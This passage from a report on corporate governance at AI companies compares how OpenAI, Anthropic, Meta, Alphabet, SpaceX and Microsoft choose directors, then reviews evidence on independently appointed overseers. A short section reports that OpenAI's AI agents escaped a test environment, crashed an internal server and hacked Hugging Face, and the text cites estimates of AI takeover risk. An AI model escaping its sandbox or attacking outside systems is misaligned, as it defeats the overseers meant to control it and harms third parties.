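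Critics immediately questioned the Foundation's independence. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not respond when a reporter asked what safeguards would keep the Foundation independent. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Weissman, a critic of the deal, called the nonprofit's control "illusory", arguing that there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. Limited evidence that it had done so emerged seven months later, when Kolter testified about the safety committee's work.

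OpenAI is considering a stock market listing as early as 2027, but this would probably not change much about how directors are chosen. Because the Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors, the Group would probably qualify as a controlled company and be exempt from some of the exchange's independence rules, though the agreement with California imposes similar rules. The SEC's rule on disclosing who recommended a new director would apply only to directors who join after the listing, and companies often ignore it.

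### The appointments of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez, head of the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the American custody bank BNY, to both boards. In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) quotes Taylor as saying that their experience would matter as OpenAI served "more businesses and people around the world". Dina sees the appointments as preparation for a stock market listing. Both explanations concern the business and have little to do with restraining it.

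Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical assessment by lawyers and advocates who had followed the restructuring, notes that Nubank and BNY are both customers of OpenAI. It finds commercial ties to OpenAI or its market among six of the ten directors at the time, including Altman. Some of these ties are more serious than others. A bank that buys software from OpenAI can buy it elsewhere, and its chief executive gains little personally from flattering Altman. Under the New York Stock Exchange's test, a large bank could spend many millions of dollars a year with OpenAI before its chief executive stopped counting as independent. Taylor's tie looks closer, because his company Sierra builds its chatbots with OpenAI's models.

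The agreement set a deadline of late October 2026 for adding a second director who would sit only on the Foundation's board. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano on September 9. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend, and later advised the US government on testing advanced models. He also joined the safety committee, and he can attend OpenAI Group's board meetings but not vote.

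The OpenAI Foundation described Christiano as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate, and said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". It did not say who had proposed him. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that grades the company's compliance, called the appointment the bare minimum and suspected it was a public relations move. OpenAI was under pressure over safety at the time. In July it had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

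Delaware asked only for two directors outside OpenAI Group's board, and Kolter and Christiano meet that condition. California's condition refers to "at least one current NFP director", where NFP means the nonprofit, so whether Christiano's appointment met it depends on what "current" means. If "current" meant someone already on the board in October 2025, Christiano would not count, and one of the existing directors should have given up a seat at OpenAI Group. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment was enough, and the regulators probably read the condition the same way.

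Christiano does not look like someone a chief executive would choose as an easy overseer. On the day he joined, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He estimated that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He said that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that he was encouraged by how seriously the board and the company's leaders took the problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that by November Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, and that he said of some of the AI labs' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now".

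If public pressure helped Christiano get the seat, that would fit the bargaining account. Altman's bargaining position was strongest in November 2023, when the company seemed about to collapse without him. After the Hugging Face incident, with a regulators' deadline approaching, OpenAI had a greater need for a director outsiders would trust.

The table gives the Foundation's 11 directors in December 2026. The ties come mainly from Not For Private Gain.

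| Director | Joined | Role at OpenAI, or tie to it |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | 2015 (off the board from November 2023 to March 2024) | Chief executive |
| Adam D'Angelo | 2018 | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major customer |
| Bret Taylor | November 2023 | Chairs both boards; runs Sierra, which uses OpenAI's models |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | March 2024 | None listed |
| Nicole Seligman | March 2024 | None listed |
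| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | None listed |
| Zico Kolter | August 2024 | None listed; Foundation board only |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | January 2025 | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-centre fund |
| David Vélez | July 2026 | Runs Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | July 2026 | Runs BNY, a customer |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | Former employee; Foundation board only |

Summers is missing because he resigned in November 2025, after revelations about his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

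### OpenAI's co-option before and after

Co-option is the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office. Of the six directors in November 2023, only Toner, who joined in 2021, had arrived since Altman became chief executive. D'Angelo and McCauley had joined in 2018, and the other three were already on the board by then. Co-option was therefore 1/6, or 0.17.

Altman took office as CEO in 2019 and again in November 2023, so for later boards, the count of directors who joined after he took office can start from either date. Taylor and Summers joined as part of the deal for his return, so the last column does not count them among those who joined after he returned.

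| Board | Directors | Co-option, counting from 2019 | Co-option, counting from Altman's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 17, 2023, before the dismissal | 6 | 0.17 | Does not apply |
| After the deal | 3 | 0.67 | 0 |
| March 2024 | 7 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| May 2026 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| December 2026 | 11 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

Leaving Altman out of the calculation raises the first figure to 0.20 and the latest ones to 0.90 and 0.80. Whichever method one uses, OpenAI went from well below the 0.47 average that Coles and colleagues found at US companies to well above it. The share of directors who were independent and had joined before Altman took office fell from two in six to one in eleven. That one director, D'Angelo, has business ties of his own. They include Quora's purchases and, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, his personal shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract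 with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California.

Toner was the only co-opted director in 2023, and she voted to dismiss Altman, the chief executive under whom she had joined. Apart from Altman, the other four directors had all joined earlier. Three of them voted to dismiss him, and Brockman did not. Five people are too few to refute the statistical tendency in these numbers, but their votes show that a director's joining date is a poor guide to what that director will do.

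Today's figures have the same weakness. Christiano has publicly told AI labs to stop some of their work, but he raises co-option exactly as much as Vince does. He also worked at OpenAI at the same time as Altman, so a researcher who counts shared employers, as Fracassi and Tate did, might well class him as a friend of the chief executive.

### Has the board or its safety committee refused management since 2023?

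The clearest evidence comes from Kolter's sworn testimony in May 2026. He said that the safety committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions a request for information or more data before the final review had ended up delaying a release. Lopatto and Field, covering the trial for The Verge, also reported the two formal requests. Kolter also said that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority, according to Not For Private Gain, which cites the trial transcript.

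So the committee does more than approve whatever it receives. But OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Managers may not have pushed back because they gave way out of respect for the committee, or because they agreed each time that the model needed more work. Only a case in which the committee stopped a release that managers wanted would show that it can refuse them.

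OpenAI delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026, less than three weeks after Christiano joined. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns raised by the company's researchers. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Management seems to have made this decision, though the committee may have been involved privately.

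The committee cannot refuse something it has not heard about, and the Hugging Face incident suggests that this limits what it can do. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's tests on June 27, but advised that stopping the test was not required. In early July the agents crashed an internal server, and the company patched it and resumed testing. The attack on Hugging Face followed. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation, but has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings.

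The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. When asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor answered that the public benefit corporation "ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. The question was about research, so he may still think the nonprofit is responsible for oversight. But his answer suggests that the committee relies on OpenAI Group's employees for most of what it knows.

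No public record shows the full board voting down a proposal from Altman since November 2023, but such a vote could have gone unreported because OpenAI does not publish its directors' votes. Minutes can also be wrong. When OpenAI was creating its for-profit company, director Holden Karnofsky objected that the plan undervalued the nonprofit. The New Yorker's reporters found notes from the time that recorded him voting against the plan. After a lawyer warned that his dissent might prompt questions about the new structure, the minutes recorded an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI disputes this and told the reporters that several employees remember him abstaining.

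Piedmont Exedra reports that three witnesses at Musk's trial, including a former safety employee and a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. They could not say what the current board discusses in private. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when the safety committee has required changes or delayed a model, and to publish the board resolution that defines the committee's powers.

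## Who chooses the directors at Anthropic and at founder-controlled AI companies?

OpenAI's chief executive sits on its nonprofit board, which elects its own new members. Anthropic gave an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the right to elect a majority of its directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's seven co-founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, control the vote for the other directors.

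The founders gained that control when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, which brought their special share into force. Anthropic priced the shares at $83 on November 18, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the money raised at a record $81.3 billion. Anthropic had described its new voting arrangements in a registration statement, the document a company files before such a sale. In early November it amended the filing to add third-quarter results and new text about AI safety, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

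### How trustees get their seats

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 because it expected some of its decisions to affect people far beyond its shareholders. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted its directors to have the right incentives to balance investors' interests against its public purpose in those decisions. It therefore created Class T shares, which let the trust elect and remove certain directors. The trust controlled one of the board's five seats at first and now controls four of seven.

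Anthropic chose the first five trustees itself because there were no trustees yet to vote, after a search that it said took a year. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the trustees elect new ones. The trust is therefore self-perpetuating, like the OpenAI Foundation's board, except that no Anthropic executive has a vote. However, Anthropic says the trustees choose new members "in consultation with" the company.

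How much influence this gives executives depends on what consultation involves. An executive who hears a name the day before the announcement has almost no influence, while one who suggests names, or whose objection ends a candidacy, has a great deal. In the latter case, the trust would not be choosing directors independently of the executives.

The trust agreement might settle the question, but it was not public in early October, when loops, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, looked for it for *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026). The writer also found references to a separate, non-public voting agreement that may oblige the trust to choose directors in particular ways. Later that month, a Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), still described the trust's rules as undisclosed.

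Because terms are short, a trustee who wants to stay needs the other trustees' support every year. If the trustees consult executives about renewals as well as new members, executives could object within a year to keeping a trustee who obstructed them. If they don't, trustees depend on one another for renewal, which protects them from executives but may discourage disagreement within the trust.

### Departures and appointments in 2026

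Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and now chairs the trust, is the only one of the five original trustees still serving. Paul Christiano, another original trustee, left in 2024 and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026.

In January 2026, Anthropic announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had become a trustee and that two of the original trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, had finished their terms. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in June. Cuéllar left the trust for an executive post in August. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. The fourth current trustee is Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank and joined in 2025. *Anthropic’s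 dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that the fifth seat is empty. Going by these dates, only three or four of the trust's five seats were filled at any time during the year.

Cuéllar's move raises the same concern as Fidji Simo's at OpenAI. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar wanted the job while he was a trustee. But Anthropic's safeguard is that trustees have no financial interest in the company, which doesn't cover jobs they may hope to be offered later. When a trustee leaves for an executive post, the others may also wonder whether they could get one.

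Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four current trustees clearly cover the last three fields, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' main job is to choose directors, so they do not have to test AI models themselves. But they need to recognise a director who would notice when the tests were inadequate, which is harder without knowing the field.

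### Who elects each director

Before the offering, three groups elected Anthropic's board. The table combines the account by loops with a Reuters report on the draft filing, which Ya Libnan reprinted as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

| Seats | Who elected them before the offering | Who elects them now | Directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Holders of common shares | The founders' company and holders of Class A shares | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei |
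| 1 | Investors with preferred shares | The founders' company and holders of Class A shares | Yasmin Razavi before the offering; the draft filing did not name anyone for afterwards |
| 4 | The trust | The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and, in early October, an empty seat |

Hastings co-founded Netflix and is the board's lead independent director. Liddell, a former White House official, joined in February 2026. Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis and joined in April. When Anthropic announced his appointment, Daniela Amodei praised his work on more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry. That experience is relevant to safety because drug companies also have to show that a product is safe before releasing it.

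Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report. The trust elected both of them to the board. Neither is an AI researcher, unlike Christiano and Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee.

The empty seat had belonged to Jay Kreps, who resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, as loops suggests. Five months later the trust had not replaced him. On a full board, the trust's four directors could outvote the other three and, if all four agreed, dismiss the chief executive. With the seat empty, the trust had only three of the six directors. Under the charter in force before the offering, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. The trust's directors could therefore vote together on an ordinary question, such as the budget, and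 still lose to the Amodeis and the investors' director.

A vote on Dario Amodei's own dismissal would surely count as a conflict, so he could not have broken a tie, but he would not have needed to, because a tied motion ordinarily fails. The trust left one seat empty and so gave up the majority that its Class T shares entitled it to. Finding a good director takes time, and the trust may have been looking hard. It was also short of members itself throughout that period.

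### The founders' share

Immediately before the offering closed, Anthropic issued a single Class F share to a limited liability company owned by the seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. It carries no right to profits, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock.

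The public buys Class A shares, which have one vote each but together cannot have more than 49.9% of the total vote. Anthropic warns buyers of these shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". A fourth class, Class N, has no votes except where the law requires them. Its holders are mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google.

The founders' financial stake is much smaller than their voting power. Lichtenberg reports that each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. That implies about 17 billion shares in all, of which the seven founders own roughly a tenth. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would not reduce the LLC's 50.1%.

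Any four of the seven founders can decide how the LLC votes. If no four agree, the LLC must divide its votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders. Suppose three founders support a candidate for the board, three oppose and one abstains, while Class A holders vote 70% to 30% in favour. The LLC's votes then also split 70 to 30, and the candidate wins. Outside shareholders can decide an election only when no four founders agree.

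Dario Amodei has one of the seven votes in the LLC, so four of the other founders could vote him off the board. But all seven founders are insiders, and most hold senior jobs under him. Together they elect three of the directors who oversee them. A founder who quits the company, dies or sells too many shares leaves the LLC, and the other founders can remove a member for cause.

Anthropic's justification is that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cites people familiar with the plan who said it aimed to insulate the founders from pressure by outside shareholders. That is a serious reason at a company that may have to delay profitable products, because shareholders who disliked a delay could otherwise elect three directors to argue against it. Anthropic tells investors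 that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests.

The founders' share does not make the founders easier to oversee, however. Before the offering, investors elected one director without needing the founders' votes. Now the founders decide who fills that seat too. The board lost its only member elected by neither the trust nor the common shareholders.

Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes before 2026. They asked for them shortly before a record share sale, when investors had much to gain by agreeing. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that the company asked its shareholders to approve the plan. The timing fits Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model, in which successful executives gain more say over the board.

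The founders' control ends if fewer than three of the seven remain in the LLC for 90 days, because the Class F share then lapses. The board then divides into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, so only about a third of the directors stand for election in any year. Such a board makes a hostile takeover harder, and Anthropic has long worried about AI falling into dangerous hands. Most large US companies have moved the other way this century and elect all their directors annually, which makes them more responsive to shareholders. The trust would keep its power to elect the majority of the board, because the Class T share has no expiry date.

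### Can founders and employees overrule the trust?

The trust's power has always had limits. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers who worked on the trust's design, describes a safeguard for stockholders that requires a supermajority, a share of the votes well above half. The required share grows over time, because the company would need to be more firmly committed to the trust as its technology became more powerful. The lawyers also write that Anthropic regarded the arrangement as a "modest experiment".

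AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. It raised the concern that investors would get rid of the trust as soon as it cost them money.

Under the 2026 arrangements, the concern is about the company's own staff rather than its investors. Mowshowitz concluded from the registration statement that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, a fifth class that carries no right to profits and a vote only on limited matters. If he is right, the founders cannot override the trust alone, but they can with the support of people who work for them.

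Employees may be a check on the founders. Many people join Anthropic because they care about safety, and they would know more than any outside shareholder about whether the trust was right. But they depend on executives for pay, promotion and information, and they own stock that could lose value if the trust forced out a successful chief executive. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. In a similar dispute at Anthropic, a comparable majority might well vote with the founders.

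Such an override matters even if nobody uses it. Trustees who expect to lose a dispute may not start one, and a director who knows that the trust could be overruled has less reason to rely on its protection. But executives who had to ask thousands of employees to strip the trust of its powers would start a very public argument, which a company that depends on the confidence of customers and regulators has reason to avoid.

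The trust also cannot run the company in the meantime. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic expressly denies trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, though they can give advice and change the directors. According to loops, the company must also notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees could then ask their directors to stop the action, but would need enough of those directors on the board to win the vote.

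### An executive on the nominating committee

Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company because the trust elects most of the board. Anthropic has used the resulting exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. She is also the company's president, the chair of its board and the chief executive's sister. Anthropic declined to comment when Reuters reported on its governance.

So the trust, which exists partly to keep executives from dominating the board, is also the reason Anthropic can put an executive on its nominating committee. Guo and Masulis's study suggests that this matters, because boards responded more to poor results after the exchanges barred executives from nominating committees at most companies. Dario Amodei is not on Anthropic's committee, but a committee that includes his sister and closest colleague is hardly more likely to propose someone he would object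 to than one he sat on himself.

Daniela Amodei's place on the committee adds little for the three seats that the founders can already decide how to fill. The trust has the final vote on the other four. If the committee also finds or screens candidates for the trust, she would be an executive helping to choose the names from which trustees pick, much as Leo Apotheker did at HP. Her place matters much less if the trustees run their own search.

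Executives' involvement is visible mainly in the announcements. Daniela Amodei welcomed Cuéllar and Bernanke to the trust and Narasimhan to the board. In the announcement about Bernanke, Anthropic described the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, and Amodei said that his judgment would help the company anticipate AI's economic effects. Her comments are not evidence that she chose the newcomers, since any company would welcome a new overseer warmly. But she described them mainly as advisers and said little about what they might refuse.

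### Has the trust or its directors opposed management?

There is no public record of the trust removing a director, or of a director it elected voting against a proposal from management. Anthropic does not publish its directors' votes, and the trust does not have to file public reports. Any opposition could therefore have stayed private, as it did at OpenAI until Kolter testified in court.

Anthropic has restrained itself in ways that an overseer might have demanded. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and it decided not to build image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. The company presents these as its own decisions. The record would look the same whether the trustees already agreed with the executives about safety or never dared to object.

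The trust's ability to refuse will be tested only when the trust and the company disagree. Disagreement has become more likely since the offering, because the company now answers to public investors as well as its founders. Trustees also have a harder time knowing whether they would win, since the founders and employees may be able to overrule them.

### Anthropic's co-option figure

Dario Amodei has been chief executive since Anthropic began in 2021, so every director who joined later counts as co-opted. The board had six members just before the offering. Assuming co-founder Daniela Amodei was a member from the start, four of the six count as co-opted: Razavi, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan.

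*Co-option = 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67*

Excluding Dario Amodei, the figure is 4/5, or 0.80. If newcomers fill both the trust's empty seat and the third seat that the founders control, it will be 5/7, or 0.71. The US average was 0.47, and OpenAI's latest figure is 0.82.

Every outside director at Anthropic counts as co-opted, as at any company that its founder has always run, so its non-co-opted independence is zero. Under this measure, Hastings, whom the trust elected, counts the same as Razavi, whom investors elected, or an old friend whom Amodei might have brought in himself.

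Weighting directors by their time on the board gives a very different result. The Amodeis have each served for more than five years, Razavi for about three and a half and Hastings for about a year and a half, while Liddell and Narasimhan have served for months. Co-opted directors therefore account for only about a third of total tenure, close to the US average of 31%. Anthropic's board looks ordinary on this measure because most of its outside directors are new.

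Counting seats by who elects them is more informative here. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders can decide the other three. But this count also omits important facts, including that the trust consults with the company, that it left a seat empty for months, and that founders and employees could overrule it.

### How other AI companies elect their boards

Shares with unequal votes have become common at technology companies. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. These returns suggest that many investors have had little reason to regret accepting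 founder control, but they don't show that it makes companies perform better, because founders of the most promising companies can demand more votes.

**Meta.** Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chair and chief executive, held about 61% of the votes in 2025, mostly through shares that carry ten votes each. He can therefore elect or remove every director who oversees him. Dina Powell McCormick joined the board in April 2025, left it that December and became Meta's president a few weeks later, so Meta too has hired an overseer as an executive. Other shareholders can raise objections at the annual meeting but cannot win a vote without Zuckerberg's support. According to a Reuters report published by Ya Libnan, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who tried to raise such issues at its meetings.

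**Alphabet.** Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, together held slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes in 2025 through shares with ten votes each. Both are directors, but the chief executive is Sundar Pichai, who cannot elect the board that oversees him. If Page and Brin lost confidence in Pichai, they could replace any directors who protected him. Alphabet's board is therefore more independent of its chief executive than Meta's is, but no more independent of its founders. The distinction is less clear when a founder takes part in the company's work, as Brin has done on its AI models since 2023.

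**SpaceX**, Elon Musk's rocket company and the owner of the AI developer xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026. Reuters reported before the sale that Musk, the chief executive, could keep control of the board, and its later article on Anthropic said the offering had concentrated power with him. A director who wanted to restrain xAI would therefore keep the seat only as long as Musk allowed it. Musk can use this power alone, while at Anthropic the equivalent power covers three seats and requires a majority of seven founders, so any one founder might be outvoted.

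No founder or other shareholder controls Microsoft. Each share has one vote, the largest shareholders are fund managers that each hold less than a tenth of the shares, and directors stand for election every year. A committee of independent directors proposes the candidates, so a chief executive can influence the choice only informally, as studies of ordinary company boards describe. Satya Nadella, chief executive since 2014, also chairs the board, and by 2025 every other director had joined after he took the job. Co-option was therefore above 0.9, higher than at Anthropic or OpenAI, even though Microsoft is the only one of the six companies where outside shareholders could vote out the whole board if enough of them agreed.

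## Do overseers appointed through an independent channel oppose management more?

None of the AI companies publishes enough about its directors' votes to show whether overseers chosen independently of executives, such as the directors elected by Anthropic's trust, oppose executives more often. Better comparisons come from studies of pollution auditors in India and company directors in Italy, Israel, Germany and the US. In every case, though, the overseers differed in more than who appointed them, such as in their pay, the checks on their work or the interests of their appointers.

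### Pollution auditors whom the plants did not hire

The only large randomised experiment took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 highly polluting plants there have had to hire an outside auditor, who measures their air and water pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. On paper, the scheme has safeguards. For example, a firm can audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports.

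Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly picked about half of the plants and changed four things there in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
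- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Other plants reported paying 24,000 on average.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

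An honest audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so auditors who charged 24,000 probably often skipped some measurements. Auditors hired by the plants they audited reported that 93% of those plants were within the legal limit for particles in smoke, and most of the reported figures were just below the limit. When engineers repeated the measurements, 59% of the plants were above it.

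The next table covers all the pollutants and uses the regression estimates of Duflo and colleagues.

| Who chose the auditor | Readings within the limit, according to the engineers | Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant | 55.7% | 84.5% | 28.8 points |
| The researchers, at random | 61.5% | 66.9% | 5.4 points |

The new arrangement therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports that a plant was within the limit. About 30% of plants in each group filed no report, but adjusting for this made little difference to the result.

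The improvement came from the same audit firms reporting more honestly once the plant could no longer reward them for leniency, not from the use of more honest firms. Some firms worked in both groups at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports across the two groups and found that these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when the plant had not chosen them. Selection therefore cannot be the main reason for the original bias. A likelier reason is that auditors hoped for further work, because a reputation for leniency would attract more customers.

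Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much of the effect came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plant. Auditors in the new system reported higher pollution in the first year, before the accuracy bonus existed, and their reported figures jumped again when the bonus began. Late in the experiment, the engineers began to visit plants that still hired their own auditors, and audit firms whose work the engineers had recently checked then reported more accurately at those plants. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that checks can improve honesty even when plants still choose their own auditors.

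They also argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody checked the readings. Checks alone would also be weak, because auditors hired by plants would still want a reputation for leniency. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for combining independent appointment with adequate pay and outside checks, but much weaker evidence for independent appointment alone.

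The plants responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator's enforcement explains this pattern, since it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases with a reading more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases with a reading less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports changed plants' behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant, for a cost of $1,300.

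Another engineer can measure the pollution an auditor reports, so the researchers in Gujarat could tell which auditors were lying and pay them less. A director's judgment about whether to keep a chief executive can't be checked this way. Some of a safety committee's work is closer to auditing, such as finding out whether staff reported a test result accurately, and the Gujarat design would be easier to copy for that work.

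### Directors whom minority shareholders elect in Italy

Most listed companies in Italy have a controlling shareholder, who could ordinarily elect the whole board. A 2005 law reserves at least one seat for other shareholders through a system called list voting. Any shareholder or group with enough shares, generally 1% to 2% of the company, can propose a list of candidates. The list with the most votes fills most of the board, and at least one director comes from the runner-up. The law disqualifies a runner-up list with ties to the winner, so that a controlling shareholder can't take the reserved seat with a second list.

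Suppose a controlling shareholder owns 45% of a company with nine directors and a group of investment funds owns 16%. The controlling shareholder's list of candidates wins 53% of the votes and the funds' list wins 20%. At least one of the nine directors comes from the funds' list, although the controlling shareholder could have outvoted the funds for every seat. Executives have no say over who is on the funds' list.

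For *Dissenting Directors* (2016), Marchetti, Siciliano and Ventoruzzo searched company filings and newspapers from 2003 to early 2016 for independent directors who had openly opposed the rest of the board. They found 54 cases: 23 votes against a proposal, five abstentions and 26 resignations in protest. For comparison, they collected 73 cases without an open dispute, mostly resignations for reasons such as health or lack of time. Minority shareholders had appointed 42.5% of the directors in the disputes and 5.4% of those in the comparison group.

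These percentages do not show how often each kind of director dissents. That would also require the share of independent directors' seats that minority shareholders had filled:

*Relative rate = (minority directors' share of disputes ÷ their share of seats) ÷ (other independent directors' share of disputes ÷ their share of seats)*

If minority shareholders had filled 5.4% of these seats, as in the comparison group, their directors would have been about 13 times as likely as other independent directors to end up in an open dispute. If they had filled 15%, their directors would have been about four times as likely. The estimate of four times is probably more accurate for the later years, because by 2014 around two-fifths of listed companies had at least one minority director.

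Some of that difference may come from the companies. Disputes were more common at larger companies, at those with less concentrated ownership and after poor results. Investment funds can also win seats most easily at large companies with dispersed owners. Unlike Jiang and colleagues in China, Marchetti and colleagues did not compare directors voting on the same proposal, so they cannot tell whether disputes arose because the director was combative or because the company was in trouble. A single outspoken director also accounts for many of the disputes in telecommunications, the industry with the most disputes.

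The sample also depends on disputes that somebody made public, because Italian companies do not have to publish how each director voted. Directors elected by investment funds may have more reason to tell the press about their objections, which would make them look more combative than they are in the boardroom. Directors also have a legal motive to dissent. Under Italian law, they can escape liability for a harmful decision if they have their objection written into the minutes and notify the company's statutory auditors.

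List voting changes who appoints a director and also whose interests the director is likely to favour. In law, a minority director owes the same duties to all shareholders as any other director, and the investment funds' association requires its nominees to be independent of both the funds and the company. But Marchetti and colleagues think directors inevitably feel closer to the shareholders who elected them. Of the 23 votes against a proposal, ten concerned related-party transactions, which are deals between the company and its insiders, such as a controlling shareholder. A controlling shareholder can use such deals to move money out of the company, so minority shareholders have good reason to fear them. Directors might oppose these deals because they don't depend on the controlling shareholder or because they share the funds' interests, and either reason would lead to the same vote.

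Two studies do not rely on disputes reported in newspapers. Fera and Vinciguerra (2022), in *Minorities’ Representativeness on the Board*, examined whether companies followed the required procedures for related-party transactions. Minority directors made full compliance more likely, while ordinary independent directors were ineffective. This is close to the comparison we want because both kinds of director pass tests of independence and differ mainly in who elected them. *Enhancing Board Monitoring Tasks*, a study of the largest listed Italian companies from 2008 to 2017, found that boards with a minority-elected director monitored management more, especially if institutional investors had elected the director. But investors choose where to nominate candidates and may prefer companies already open to scrutiny.

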